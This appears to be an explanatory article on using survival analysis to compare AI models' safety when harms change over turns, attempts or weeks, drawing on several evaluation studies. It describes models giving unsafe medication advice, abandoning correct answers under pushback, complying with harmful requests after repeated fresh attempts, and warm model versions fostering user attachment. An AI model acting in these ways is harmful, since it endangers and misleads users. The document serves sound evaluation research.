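# Comparing the safety of AI models when harms change over time: statistical design

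## What is being compared, and how is time counted?

A comparative safety evaluation gives two AI models the same tasks and counts how often each one does something harmful. Usually one is a new model and the other, the baseline, is the model or older version that evaluators compare it with. The result is usually one failure rate per model, and the model with the lower rate is considered safer. This works when the difference between the models stays about the same however long people use them. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on when the evaluators stop measuring. Medical statisticians face the same problem in trials where one drug does worse than another at first but better later. They analyze such data with methods called survival analysis, most of which apply to AI models with little change.

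Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran eight large language models through 500 scripted medical conversations of three turns each, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. In every script the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, asks for medication advice, and then repeats the request twice from other angles. An answer counts as unsafe if it advances the plan, such as by confirming a drug or giving a dose. On the first turn, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered unsafely in 25.8% of conversations and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini in 33.8%. Over all three turns, 97.2% of Gemini's conversations contained an unsafe answer, compared with 80.8% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. Neither model succeeded the other, but treating GPT-5.4 Mini as the baseline and Gemini as the "new" model gives the awkward case in which the new model fails less often in short conversations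 and more often in longer ones.

An automated judge assigned the labels. In a sample of 400 conversations, it identified 264 with an unsafe answer, while two physicians identified 282, so the true rates are probably a little higher. The ordering of the models hardly changed.

Both pairs of percentages are correct. Gemini would do better on a test made of single questions, and GPT-5.4 Mini would do better on a test made of three-turn conversations. If a test pooled the two kinds, Gemini would come out ahead at these rates once more than about 67% of the conversations ended after one turn. So the single figure depends on the length of the conversations as well as on the models. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) raise a related objection to a lung cancer trial in which 81.4% of patients relapsed on radiotherapy alone and 69.2% on radiotherapy with chemotherapy.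 Those percentages leave out how long the patients stayed well before relapsing.

Only four of the 28 possible pairs of models in Jamil and Schmitt's data reversed order between the first-turn failure rate and the rate of later failure after a safe start.

### Choosing a clock

An evaluation's clock is the unit in which it counts time, which need not be hours or days. For chatbots, the usual unit is the turn. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly, challenged the answer up to eight times with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", and recorded the turn on which the model first abandoned its correct answer. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, the natural unit is the action. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents 20 steps,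 and at each step they could take a small reward and stop or hold out for a larger one. Both clocks measure how long a model keeps to an answer or strategy within a single conversation or task.

An attempt clock suits cases where the worry is that someone who wants forbidden help will keep opening new conversations to try again. Each new conversation resets the turn count to zero but adds to the attempt count. If a model gives forbidden help on 2% of independent attempts, to use an invented figure, a person who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting it at least once.

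Time can be counted separately for each person, in either sessions or weeks of use. A session clock counts the person's separate sittings with the assistant. This count matters if the assistant remembers earlier conversations or if trust grows with practice. A week-of-use clock counts the time since the person began, whether or not they opened the assistant. After one week, someone who has used it forty times and someone who has used it once are far apart on the session clock but at the same point on the week-of-use clock. Sessions seem the better unit for a harm that builds up with exposure, and weeks for one that needs time to develop in a person's life, such as withdrawal from friends.

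Calendar time is the only time scale that has the same starting point for everyone. A provider's new content filter, or a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that spreads online, reaches people on the same day whether they are in their first week of use or their tenth. Medical studies usually replace calendar dates with time since an event. Clark and colleagues, for example, measure time from diagnosis for women diagnosed with ovarian cancer at various times in the 1990s. Doing the same in an AI study would spread the effect of one bad update across many different weeks of use, making it hard to recognise.

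Even a well-chosen measure of time can hide a difference in exposure. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, the median answer was 577 words for Gemini and 179 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so over the same number of turns a Gemini user has about three times as much text to read. The choice of starting point can also change the comparison. Li, Krishnan and Padman kept only conversations that began with a correct answer. If Jamil and Schmitt had reported only what followed a safe first answer, their comparison would have left out Gemini's early advantage.

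### Event, censoring, hazard and survival

The event is the harm that the evaluators count, so its definition must specify where harm begins. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines the event as the first turn with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and checks whether other thresholds change the results. Jamil and Schmitt use a middle label, "leaky", for answers that disclose relevant drug information without recommending anything. Counting leaky answers as failures too raises the share of failed conversations across all eight models from 71.6% to 78.7%.

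The event is the *first* unsafe answer. A later safe answer does not cancel it, because with this kind of harm the user already has the advice. Across the eight models, 63.0% of second-turn answers were unsafe, compared with 53.1% of third-turn answers. This apparent improvement is partly due to 495 conversations that went from an unsafe second answer back to a safe third one.

Some conversations end without a failure. A conversation may still be safe at the horizon, the last point at which the evaluation collects data, but it might have failed on the next turn. Others stop earlier because the user leaves or the software crashes. Statisticians call all of these conversations censored, meaning that the time of failure is known only to be later than the last observation.

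Write T for the step on which the event first happens. The hazard at step t is the chance of the event at that step among cases that have not yet had it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The vertical bar means "given that". The survival curve S(t) is the share of cases still free of the event after step t. To get that far, a case has to come through every step up to t, so the shares multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

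The hazard is a probability between 0 and 1 when time is counted in steps, and a rate that can exceed 1 when time is continuous. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, show how to convert continuous time into steps by dividing the follow-up into intervals and recording, for each person still at risk, whether the event occurred in the interval. An evaluator with exact timestamps from a month of use could likewise group them into four weekly steps.

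Jamil and Schmitt publish how many conversations followed each possible sequence of labels, which is enough to calculate the hazards for the opening case. A conversation is "at risk" in a turn if it is not yet unsafe when the turn begins.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: at risk | 500 | 371 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: first unsafe answer | 129 | 330 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: hazard | 25.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% |
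| GPT-5.4 Mini: at risk | 500 | 331 | 122 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini: first unsafe answer | 169 | 209 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini: hazard | 33.8% | 63.1% | 21.3% |

The reversal happens entirely at turn 2. Gemini's hazard more than triples at that turn, and the share of its conversations still free of an unsafe answer drops from 74.2% to 8.2%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share drops from 66.2% to 24.4%. The third-turn hazards are less reliable because they are based on the remaining 41 Gemini and 122 GPT-5.4 Mini conversations, which do not cover the same set of scenarios.

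### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Every conversation in that test ran its full three turns, so simple counting gives the survival curve. Simple counting no longer works once some conversations stop early. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which estimates the hazard at each step as d/n, where n is the number of cases still under observation and at risk, and d is the number of those that have the event at that step. It then multiplies as in the formula above.

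In an invented example, one model has ten conversations with a horizon of six turns. The first unsafe answers in eight of them come at turns 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The other two are censored, one because the user leaves after a safe third turn and the other because it is still safe at the horizon.

| Turn | At risk (n) | Events (d) | Hazard (d/n) | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
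| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.117 |

The user who left counts among those at risk for turns 1 to 3 and then drops out of n, which is why n falls from 7 to 6 although turn 3 had no event. After turn 4 the estimate is 0.467. Treating the departed user's conversation as safe throughout would give 5 out of 10, or 0.500, but would assume an outcome after turn 3 that nobody observed. Discarding the conversation would give 4 out of 9, or 0.444, but would lose three turns of good evidence. The right-hand end of such a curve is its least reliable part. Here, one conversation more or less at turn 6 would change the hazard by a third.

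All this assumes that censoring carries no information about what would have come next. In practice, according to Clark and colleagues, people who drop out should be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. Ending observation at a fixed horizon meets this condition. But if users leave because the answers have begun to alarm them, the riskiest conversations are censored just before they fail, and the model looks safer than it is. A filter that cuts off a conversation when it detects danger has the same effect. If users leave the new model for such reasons more often than they leave the baseline, the comparison is also biased.

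### The hazard ratio and four ways it can change

The hazard ratio is the new model's hazard divided by the baseline's, so a ratio below 1 means the new model has the lower hazard. In the lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues analyse, the ratio is 0.58, which they read as a 42% lower risk of relapse at any point in time for patients who also had chemotherapy. "At any point in time" is correct only if the hazards are proportional, meaning that their ratio is the same at every step. The hazards themselves may rise and fall, as long as they do so in proportion.

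The hazard ratio for Gemini against GPT-5.4 Mini is 0.76 at the first turn, 1.41 at the second and 3.09 at the third, so no single number describes it. A high baseline hazard also limits the ratio, because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a baseline hazard of 63.1%, the ratio cannot go above 1.58 however badly the new model behaves. Bogdanov and colleagues instead model the odds of the event, h/(1 − h), which have no upper limit. The second-turn odds ratio is 4.7. When hazards are small, the odds ratio and the hazard ratio are nearly equal.

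Proportional hazards can fail in many ways, but four patterns cover most of what an evaluator needs to plan for. The hazards below are invented, and the baseline's hazard is the same on every turn. The table also has a proportional row for comparison.

| New model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Event-free after turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 53.1% |
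| Proportional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 37.7% |
| Late effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 37.3% |
| Fading effect | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 42.1% |
| Reversal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.9% |
| One period only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 42.0% |

With a late effect, the models are indistinguishable at first and differ only later, so a three-turn test would find no difference. A fading effect is largest at the start and then wears off, as might happen if users learn to avoid a new model's weak spots. In a reversal, the difference changes sign. An effect can also be confined to one period, which on the calendar clock could result from a faulty update that the provider withdraws two weeks later. In the table, the new model ends up worse, but each pattern can equally favour the new model.

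The last column does little to distinguish the patterns. The proportional model and the late-effect model finish within half a percentage point of each other, but after turn 3 the proportional model has 61.4% of its conversations intact and the late-effect model has 72.9%.

Clinical statisticians use much the same catalogue. Bardo, Huber and colleagues (2024) distinguish delayed, diminishing and crossing effects in *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials*. Zhang, Greene and colleagues (2024) warn in *Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios* that early and late effects of opposite sign can cancel in an overall test. Stepwise hazards like those above are also standard for testing methods. One simulated trial in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* has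 a hazard ratio of 3 for the first two months and 0.43 after that.

### Crossing hazards and crossing survival curves

"The models cross over" can mean two things. Their hazards cross when the new model goes from being less likely to fail on the next turn to being more likely. Their survival curves cross when the new model goes from having fewer failures so far to having more.

Survival curves can cross only if the hazards cross. If the new model has the lower hazard on every turn, every factor in its survival product is larger than the baseline's, so its survival is always higher. Proportional hazards therefore rule out crossing curves. But hazards can cross without the curves crossing, as Li, Han and colleagues (2015) imply in *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* when they treat crossing curves as the narrower case. In the reversal row of the invented table,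 the hazards cross at turn 4, but the new model has built up a lead by then and still has 68.6% of its conversations intact after that turn, against the baseline's 65.6%. It falls behind only after turn 5, at 54.9% against 59.0%.

The new model may also stay ahead for the whole horizon. This happens if the hazard ratios are still 0.5 for three turns and 2 for three more, but the baseline's hazard is 0.30 on the early turns and 0.02 on the late ones. After six turns, the new model has 54.3% of its conversations intact and the baseline has 32.3%. Most of the harm happens early, where the new model is better, and doubling a very small risk afterwards adds little harm. This is why Bardo and colleagues caution that a plot of the hazard ratio over time does not show whether or when the survival curves cross. Working that out also requires the baseline's hazard.

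Their own example comes from a lung cancer trial that compared nivolumab, an immunotherapy, with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Patients on nivolumab had a higher hazard of death or progression for about the first four months and a lower one after that. The survival curves crossed roughly two months after the hazards did. A single hazard ratio for the whole trial came out close to 1, as if the drugs were equivalent. Jamil and Schmitt's data show no such lag, because Gemini's hazard jumps so far at turn 2 that the hazards and the survival curves cross on the same turn. During a lag, the model that has done less harm so far is already the more dangerous one to continue with, so two evaluators can look at the same conversations and disagree about which model is safer without either being wrong.

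## Do the harms of AI systems change over time?

In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, two models swapped ranks between the first turn and the second. There is little other evidence like this. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that safety tests concentrate on single sessions and so miss "longitudinal effects", which emerge or grow as a person keeps using a system. In their example, a user mentions depressive thoughts to a chatbot, and a record of many sessions can show a trend that a single session would miss. They are concerned with emotional dependence, lost skills, slow changes of opinion and worsening mental illness. Their paper calls for better measurement but contains no measurements of its own. Its definition also leaves out harms that shrink with use, which can reverse a comparison just as easily.

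Two models' hazards can both change over time while their ratio stays constant, so evidence that a harm changes over time does not settle how to compare the models. Researchers have mostly studied how risk changes within a model, and few of their results bear on whether one model's risk relative to another's also changes.

### Turns: giving up a correct answer

Li and colleagues put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models and analysed 36,951 turns of the resulting conversations. Some of the eight scripted challenges only express doubt or disagreement, while others are rude, appeal to emotion, claim expertise or suggest a specific wrong answer. Giving up a correct answer is a failure of reliability and could hurt someone who had asked about a drug, but the study did not measure harm.

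The risk seems to rise over the conversation. In a held-out sample of 140 conversations, 88 contained a wrong answer, and the first one came at turn 5.7 on average. Under a constant hazard, more failures would happen in the early turns, when more conversations are still at risk, so the average would be below 4.5. However, the challenges differ in kind, and if they come in the same order in every conversation, nobody can tell whether a model fails at turn 6 because of how long the conversation has run or because of what the user says at that turn.

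Li and colleagues also tested the proportional hazards assumption. One of their main tools was the Cox model, the standard regression for this kind of data:

h_i(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × x_i(t))

Here h₀(t) is a hazard shared by all conversations, which can vary over turns in any way, and x_i(t) is a feature of conversation i at turn t. The coefficient β does not depend on t, so a given value of the feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn.

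The researchers used Schoenfeld residuals to check whether a feature's effect stays constant over the turns of a conversation. At each failure, the residual is the feature's value in the conversation that failed minus its weighted average across all conversations still at risk, where those with a higher predicted hazard get more weight. If the effect is constant, the residuals should show no trend over the turns. A small p-value means a trend as strong as the one observed would be unlikely if the effect were constant.

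The features of most interest measure how abruptly the user's messages change. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The "drift" between two messages is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is close to 0 when the messages are nearly the same. The second column of p-values comes from a Cox model with extra terms that let the effect of drift differ between AI models.

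| Feature | p-value, simpler Cox model | p-value, Cox model with extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from one user message to the next | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Drift from the conversation so far to the new message | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Total drift so far | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Model interactions | not applicable | 0.003 |
| Length | 0.234 | 0.187 |

The assumption fails for drift between consecutive messages and is doubtful for drift from the conversation so far. There is no clear evidence against it for total drift or length. The "model interactions" row appears to cover the extra terms. If so, the models' different reactions to drift also change over the conversation. But no row tests model identity by itself, so the results do not show whether the hazard ratio between, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays constant from turn to turn, which an evaluator would want to know.

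The p-values also don't indicate the direction or size of the change. An abrupt message might matter more early in a conversation or more late in one, and with thousands of conversations even a slight change can produce a small p-value. It is also unclear what drift measures in this test. The challenges are fixed templates, so the drift between two of them depends mainly on which template follows which and has little to do with a user changing the subject.

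Li and colleagues also found that conversations with more total drift lasted longer, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model, and concluded that gradual drift protects against failure. But total drift can only grow, so longer conversations accumulate more of it. Because the estimate uses summaries of whole conversations, part of the link probably comes from this accumulation.

They also argue that risk accelerates, on the grounds that the Cox model forecasts the late turns badly while competing models forecast them well. But one competing model has a forecast error of 0.000 at turn 8, which would require almost perfect knowledge of which conversations survived and looks more like an artifact of the scoring.

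### Steps: three shapes of hazard

The clearest differences in shape between models come from agents playing a game. Bogdanov and colleagues ran their 20-step waiting task 84,540 times with eight models. The smaller reward was one marshmallow and the larger was two. They combined the instructions in 64 ways. Some agents played a child or a senior, some had a craving for the reward, and some could see what other agents had done.

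Agents took the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%, so about a third of all failures happened immediately. Over the other 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. A one-step test would have measured a hazard nearly ten times the average over those later steps.

This average obscures three different patterns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hazard spiked early, with most of its risk in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one at the start and another from about step 14. If taking the marshmallow were a harm, the result of comparing Gemini with Llama could depend on whether the test ran past step 14.

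The grouping is not very firm. Qwen3 appears among the steady models in one of the paper's tables and among the early-spike models in an appendix. DeepSeek 3.1 has an early spike according to the main text, but a table lists it in a separate "context-sensitive" group. Some shapes are also based on far less data than others. The researchers labelled the stated reasons for 4,545 of Gemini's failures but only 15 of GPT-4o mini's. With so few failures, a model's curve may look flat mainly because its failure rate is low.

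Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression, but it cannot show whether differences between models change over the game. It has the form

logit(h_i(t)) = α_t + X_i β

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. There is a separate α_t for each step, so the overall hazard can take any shape. X_i records the model and the instructions in run i, and β is the same at every step. The regression therefore assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by a constant amount from the first step to the last. It contains no factor-by-step terms, which would let a difference between two models widen or narrow.

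For example, playing a child rather than an adult multiplies a model's odds of taking the marshmallow by 8.65. The hazard plots show that for some models the child role mainly enlarges the early spike. The 8.65 therefore averages a stronger effect at the start and a weaker one later, and it would probably be different if the game had five steps or fifty.

The shape of the hazard also depends on the test. Removing the roles and cravings from the instructions largely eliminated the early spike and made the hazard flatter. Two laboratories using different prompts could therefore find different shapes for the same model.

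Early and late failures may differ in kind. Among agents that gave in during steps 0 to 5, 42.6% cited impulse or craving. Among those that gave in during steps 14 to 19, only 16.0% did. In this later group, 42.4% weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% mentioned fatigue. These are the agents' own explanations and may not reflect what caused their choices. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the models are reproducing the way people talk about self-control, or that tiredness doesn't come up in the game until some time has passed.

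### Attempts: asking again in a new conversation

The evidence on repeated attempts comes from Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, who took 60 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing safeguards, and sent each one to three small models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Each request went out word for word up to ten times, always in a new conversation, until the model complied at least in part. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. The published survival figures imply these counts:

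| | Requests | First success on attempts 1–5 | First success on attempts 6–10 | No success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 60 | 26 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 5 | 1 | 54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | 2 | 2 | 56 |

Phi-3 Mini's hazard falls from about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts to about 3% over the last five. Topol interprets the early period as one when the model's safeguards weaken. But every attempt starts a new conversation, so earlier attempts can't affect the model's safeguards. More likely, the easiest requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones. Topol describes the hazard for the other two models as largely constant, but they had only six and four events, so almost any hazard shape would fit.

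The hazard ratio between two models can stay constant or change as their hazards fall. With Qwen3 as the baseline, Phi-3 Mini's average hazard is about 16 times as high over the first five attempts and 4 or 5 times as high over the last five, so its disadvantage appears to fade. With Llama as the baseline, the ratio rises from about 6 to about 9, so the disadvantage appears to grow. Both trends depend on one or two late events in the baseline model, so these data cannot show whether the hazards are proportional.

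The paper's "median time" is also a poor measure of how long a model resists attacks, because it leaves out the requests that never succeeded. The paper gives a median of 2 attempts for Llama, although 90% of the requests never succeeded against that model. A median over all requests would be beyond the tenth attempt, so the 2 can only describe the six requests that succeeded. The table also gives 2 for Phi-3 Mini, but that model's survival curve does not fall below 50% until after the fifth attempt.

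Topol compared the models with log-rank tests. Phi-3 Mini did worse than each of the others (p < 0.0001 in both cases), and Llama and Qwen3 did not clearly differ (p = 0.48). Nine further tests compared the models within three categories of request. Topol counts one of these, on "general harm" (p = 0.037), as evidence that Qwen3 is more resistant than Llama in that category. In that test, four of 20 requests succeeded against Llama and none succeeded against Qwen3. If there were no real differences and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 37%. Three of the nine p-values are 0.0003 or less and would survive a correction for the number of tests.

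The judge's errors also weaken the results. On a separate set of 749 cases, it agreed with human labels in 76.5%, disagreed in 17.1% and gave an inconclusive rating in the rest. Errors matter more when time is measured in attempts, because one false alarm ends the series. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, it would record a success for nearly 10% of requests within ten attempts, even against a model that never complied, and that is about the rate for Llama. Errors that small could not explain the large gap between Phi-3 Mini and the other models, but they might explain the shapes of the other two curves.

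Phi-3 Mini seems poorly suited to brief, monitored use because its hazard is highest at the start, so a short series of attempts already includes most of its failures. Topol suggests, by contrast, that a model with a high but quickly falling hazard may suit such use.

### Weeks: engagement, attachment and wellbeing

Studies that last for weeks usually measure people rather than the model's answers. The most informative one for comparing models is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from what the researchers call relationship-seeking, where the model was warm, made jokes and talked about its own feelings,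 to relationship-avoiding, where it was formal and distant.

The pre-registered trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. Each person talked to one randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups. The trial is close to the comparison an evaluator would want, because the versions shared the same underlying model and differed only in manner.

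At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19. Engagement is not a harm, but the result shows that a difference between two versions of a model can shrink by more than half within a month.

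The researchers modelled change over time as a straight line, so the 11 and the 4 are points on fitted lines. If the lines continued, they would cross a little after session 30, but the trial stopped at session 20 and cannot show whether they would. People might instead get used to both versions, leaving a small but lasting gap.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. On average, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week overall, and rose faster with the warmer versions (p = 0.045 after correction for multiple tests). On the fitted lines, distress rose by about 5.8 points overall between the first week and the fourth, while the gap between the warmest and coldest versions widened by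 about 3.7 points.

The rise came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Fitting a straight line to the four weekly measurements makes this late jump look like a steady increase, which would suggest a different explanation. If attachment builds up with use, it should be higher by the end of an eight-week trial than by the end of a four-week one. If people are reacting to the approaching end of the trial, the same jump would appear in week 8 of the longer trial, with little in week 4. A trial that ended at different times for different people could separate these explanations.

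Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. After a month of regular use, people with relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding versions. After a single session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. Beliefs that AI is conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after regular use and 0.9 points after one session, so a one-session test would have missed both effects.

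This does not quite prove that repetition caused them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. The single-session group also answered a month after its only conversation, while the other group had just finished talking to the model. Time since the last conversation could explain some of the gap.

The trial's most direct measures of harm showed little difference between the versions. After four weeks, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The topic mattered slightly more, with people who discussed emotional topics ending with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. No such difference appeared after a single session. The researchers measured health only at the start and the end, so nobody can tell whether the difference grew steadily,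 appeared in the last week or had already begun to fade.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people. Over the month, 45% of participants both liked the model more and felt more separation distress, while 23% felt more distress although they liked it less. Kirk and colleagues consider this second pattern a sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking versions led to one more case per 23 people than relationship-avoiding versions did. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The result is tentative and based on questionnaire answers rather than diagnoses.

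A smaller trial shows that the date of a survey can affect its result. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to on a scale from 1 to 5. The groups did not differ significantly on day 1 or day 21, but the chatbot group averaged higher than the word-game group on day 7 (1.95 versus 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 versus 1.49).

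A single survey would have found an effect on day 7 but not on day 21. This looks like an effect confined to one period, but the evidence is weak. The two significant results come from up to 18 comparisons across five measures and four survey days. Guingrich and Graziano report no direct test of whether the difference shrank between day 14 and day 21, and a non-significant result does not show that the effect has gone. They also analysed only the 155 people who finished, as their pre-registration specified. Wanting company may not be a harm, since it could lead someone to call a friend. The study also used word games as the comparison, so its results don't show how two chatbots would differ.

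Changes over time can also be unrelated to the difference between systems. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied personalised models, which adapt to what they know about a user. For five days, 992 people talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and the baseline group's had neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people.

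Without the baseline group, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with changes that also happened without it. Comparing the groups cancels out any change they all share. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

The study may have missed small differences. The researchers aimed for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but ended with about 330, assuming the three groups were equal in size. They also excluded anyone who missed a session, so the findings describe people who completed all five days.

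### Would newer models behave the same way?

The turn, step and attempt studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues tested nine, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3 Mini are from 2024, and so is the Llama 3.1 70B model that Kirk and colleagues steered. They needed a model with open internals, and they note that the one they used was far smaller than the leading systems. Topol ran his three models on a laptop, without the filters that a provider may place around a commercial model. Developers have since released newer systems, and the failure rates above may not apply to them.

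The shape of a hazard over time may not carry over to new models either. Bogdanov and colleagues flattened the early spike by changing only the instructions, and new training could plausibly change a hazard as much. An evaluator who plans a test around an older model's hazard could stop before the new model's risky period begins. Running a small pilot with the models being compared would be safer.

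The companionship results may have become more relevant with time. Kirk and colleagues used an automated grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.3, on a range from −1 to 1, while engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5. If the trend has continued, current models are closer than the median 2025 model to the level at which people became most attached.

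Trial participants also differ from ordinary chatbot users. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants talk to the chatbot on a schedule, know that researchers record their conversations, and are the kind of people who volunteer. Someone who uses a companion app for hours every night gets far more exposure in a week than Kirk and colleagues' participants, who got 25 to 50 minutes. The trials are also too short to detect a harm that takes a year to develop. Kirk and colleagues' trial and a trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues each lasted four weeks, and the longest controlled study that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted twelve weeks.

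## Can the comparison reverse when neither model changes?

The comparison can reverse because the hazard is calculated only over cases that have not yet had the event. Suppose some prompts are fragile, meaning that they often draw an unsafe answer, while others are sturdy. The fragile prompts mostly fail early, so sturdy prompts make up a growing share of those still at risk. The hazard falls even though no prompt has become safer. Statisticians call this process selection, or depletion of susceptibles, and the unmeasured differences between cases frailty.

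Selection affects the two models unequally because the more harmful model uses up its fragile prompts faster. After a few attempts, most of its remaining prompts are sturdy, while the safer model still has many fragile ones. The safer model can then have the higher hazard.

### An invented example with fragile prompts

Suppose evaluators send the same 1,000 prompts to two models, repeating each prompt in a new conversation until the model gives its first unsafe answer. Half the prompts are fragile and half are sturdy. On every attempt, the baseline has a 40% chance of answering a fragile prompt unsafely and a 1% chance of answering a sturdy one unsafely. The new model's chances are half as large, at 20% and 0.5%.

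| Attempt | Fragile share of prompts at risk, baseline | Fragile share, new model | Hazard, baseline | Hazard, new model | Hazard ratio | Event-free afterwards, baseline | Event-free afterwards, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.2050 | 0.1025 | 0.50 | 79.5% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 44.6% | 0.1572 | 0.0919 | 0.58 | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 39.3% | 0.1148 | 0.0816 | 0.71 | 59.3% | 74.9% |
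| 4 | 18.2% | 34.2% | 0.0810 | 0.0717 | 0.88 | 54.5% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 29.5% | 0.0564 | 0.0625 | 1.11 | 51.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 | 7.6% | 25.1% | 0.0395 | 0.0540 | 1.37 | 49.4% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 12.3% | 0.0143 | 0.0290 | 2.03 | 45.5% | 52.9% |

At the start of attempt 6, the baseline has about 514 prompts left, 39 of them fragile, and about 20 of the 514 fail on that attempt. The new model has 651 left, 164 of them fragile, and about 35 fail. The new model's hazard is 1.37 times the baseline's, although the new model is safer on every prompt and its survival curve is higher throughout. The hazard ratio peaks at about 2 around attempt 10 and drops below 1 again at attempt 18. By attempt 30 it is 0.53, because hardly any fragile prompts remain for either model.

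An evaluator who took the 1.37 at face value might advise switching to the baseline after five failed attempts. Switching would double the hazard at attempt 6 from 5.4% to 10.8%, because a quarter of the new model's remaining prompts are fragile and the baseline fails 40% of the time on fragile prompts.

### The causal criticism of hazard ratios

Evaluators usually rely on identical prompts or random assignment to make two groups comparable. Both methods work at the start, but neither keeps the groups comparable once cases begin to drop out.

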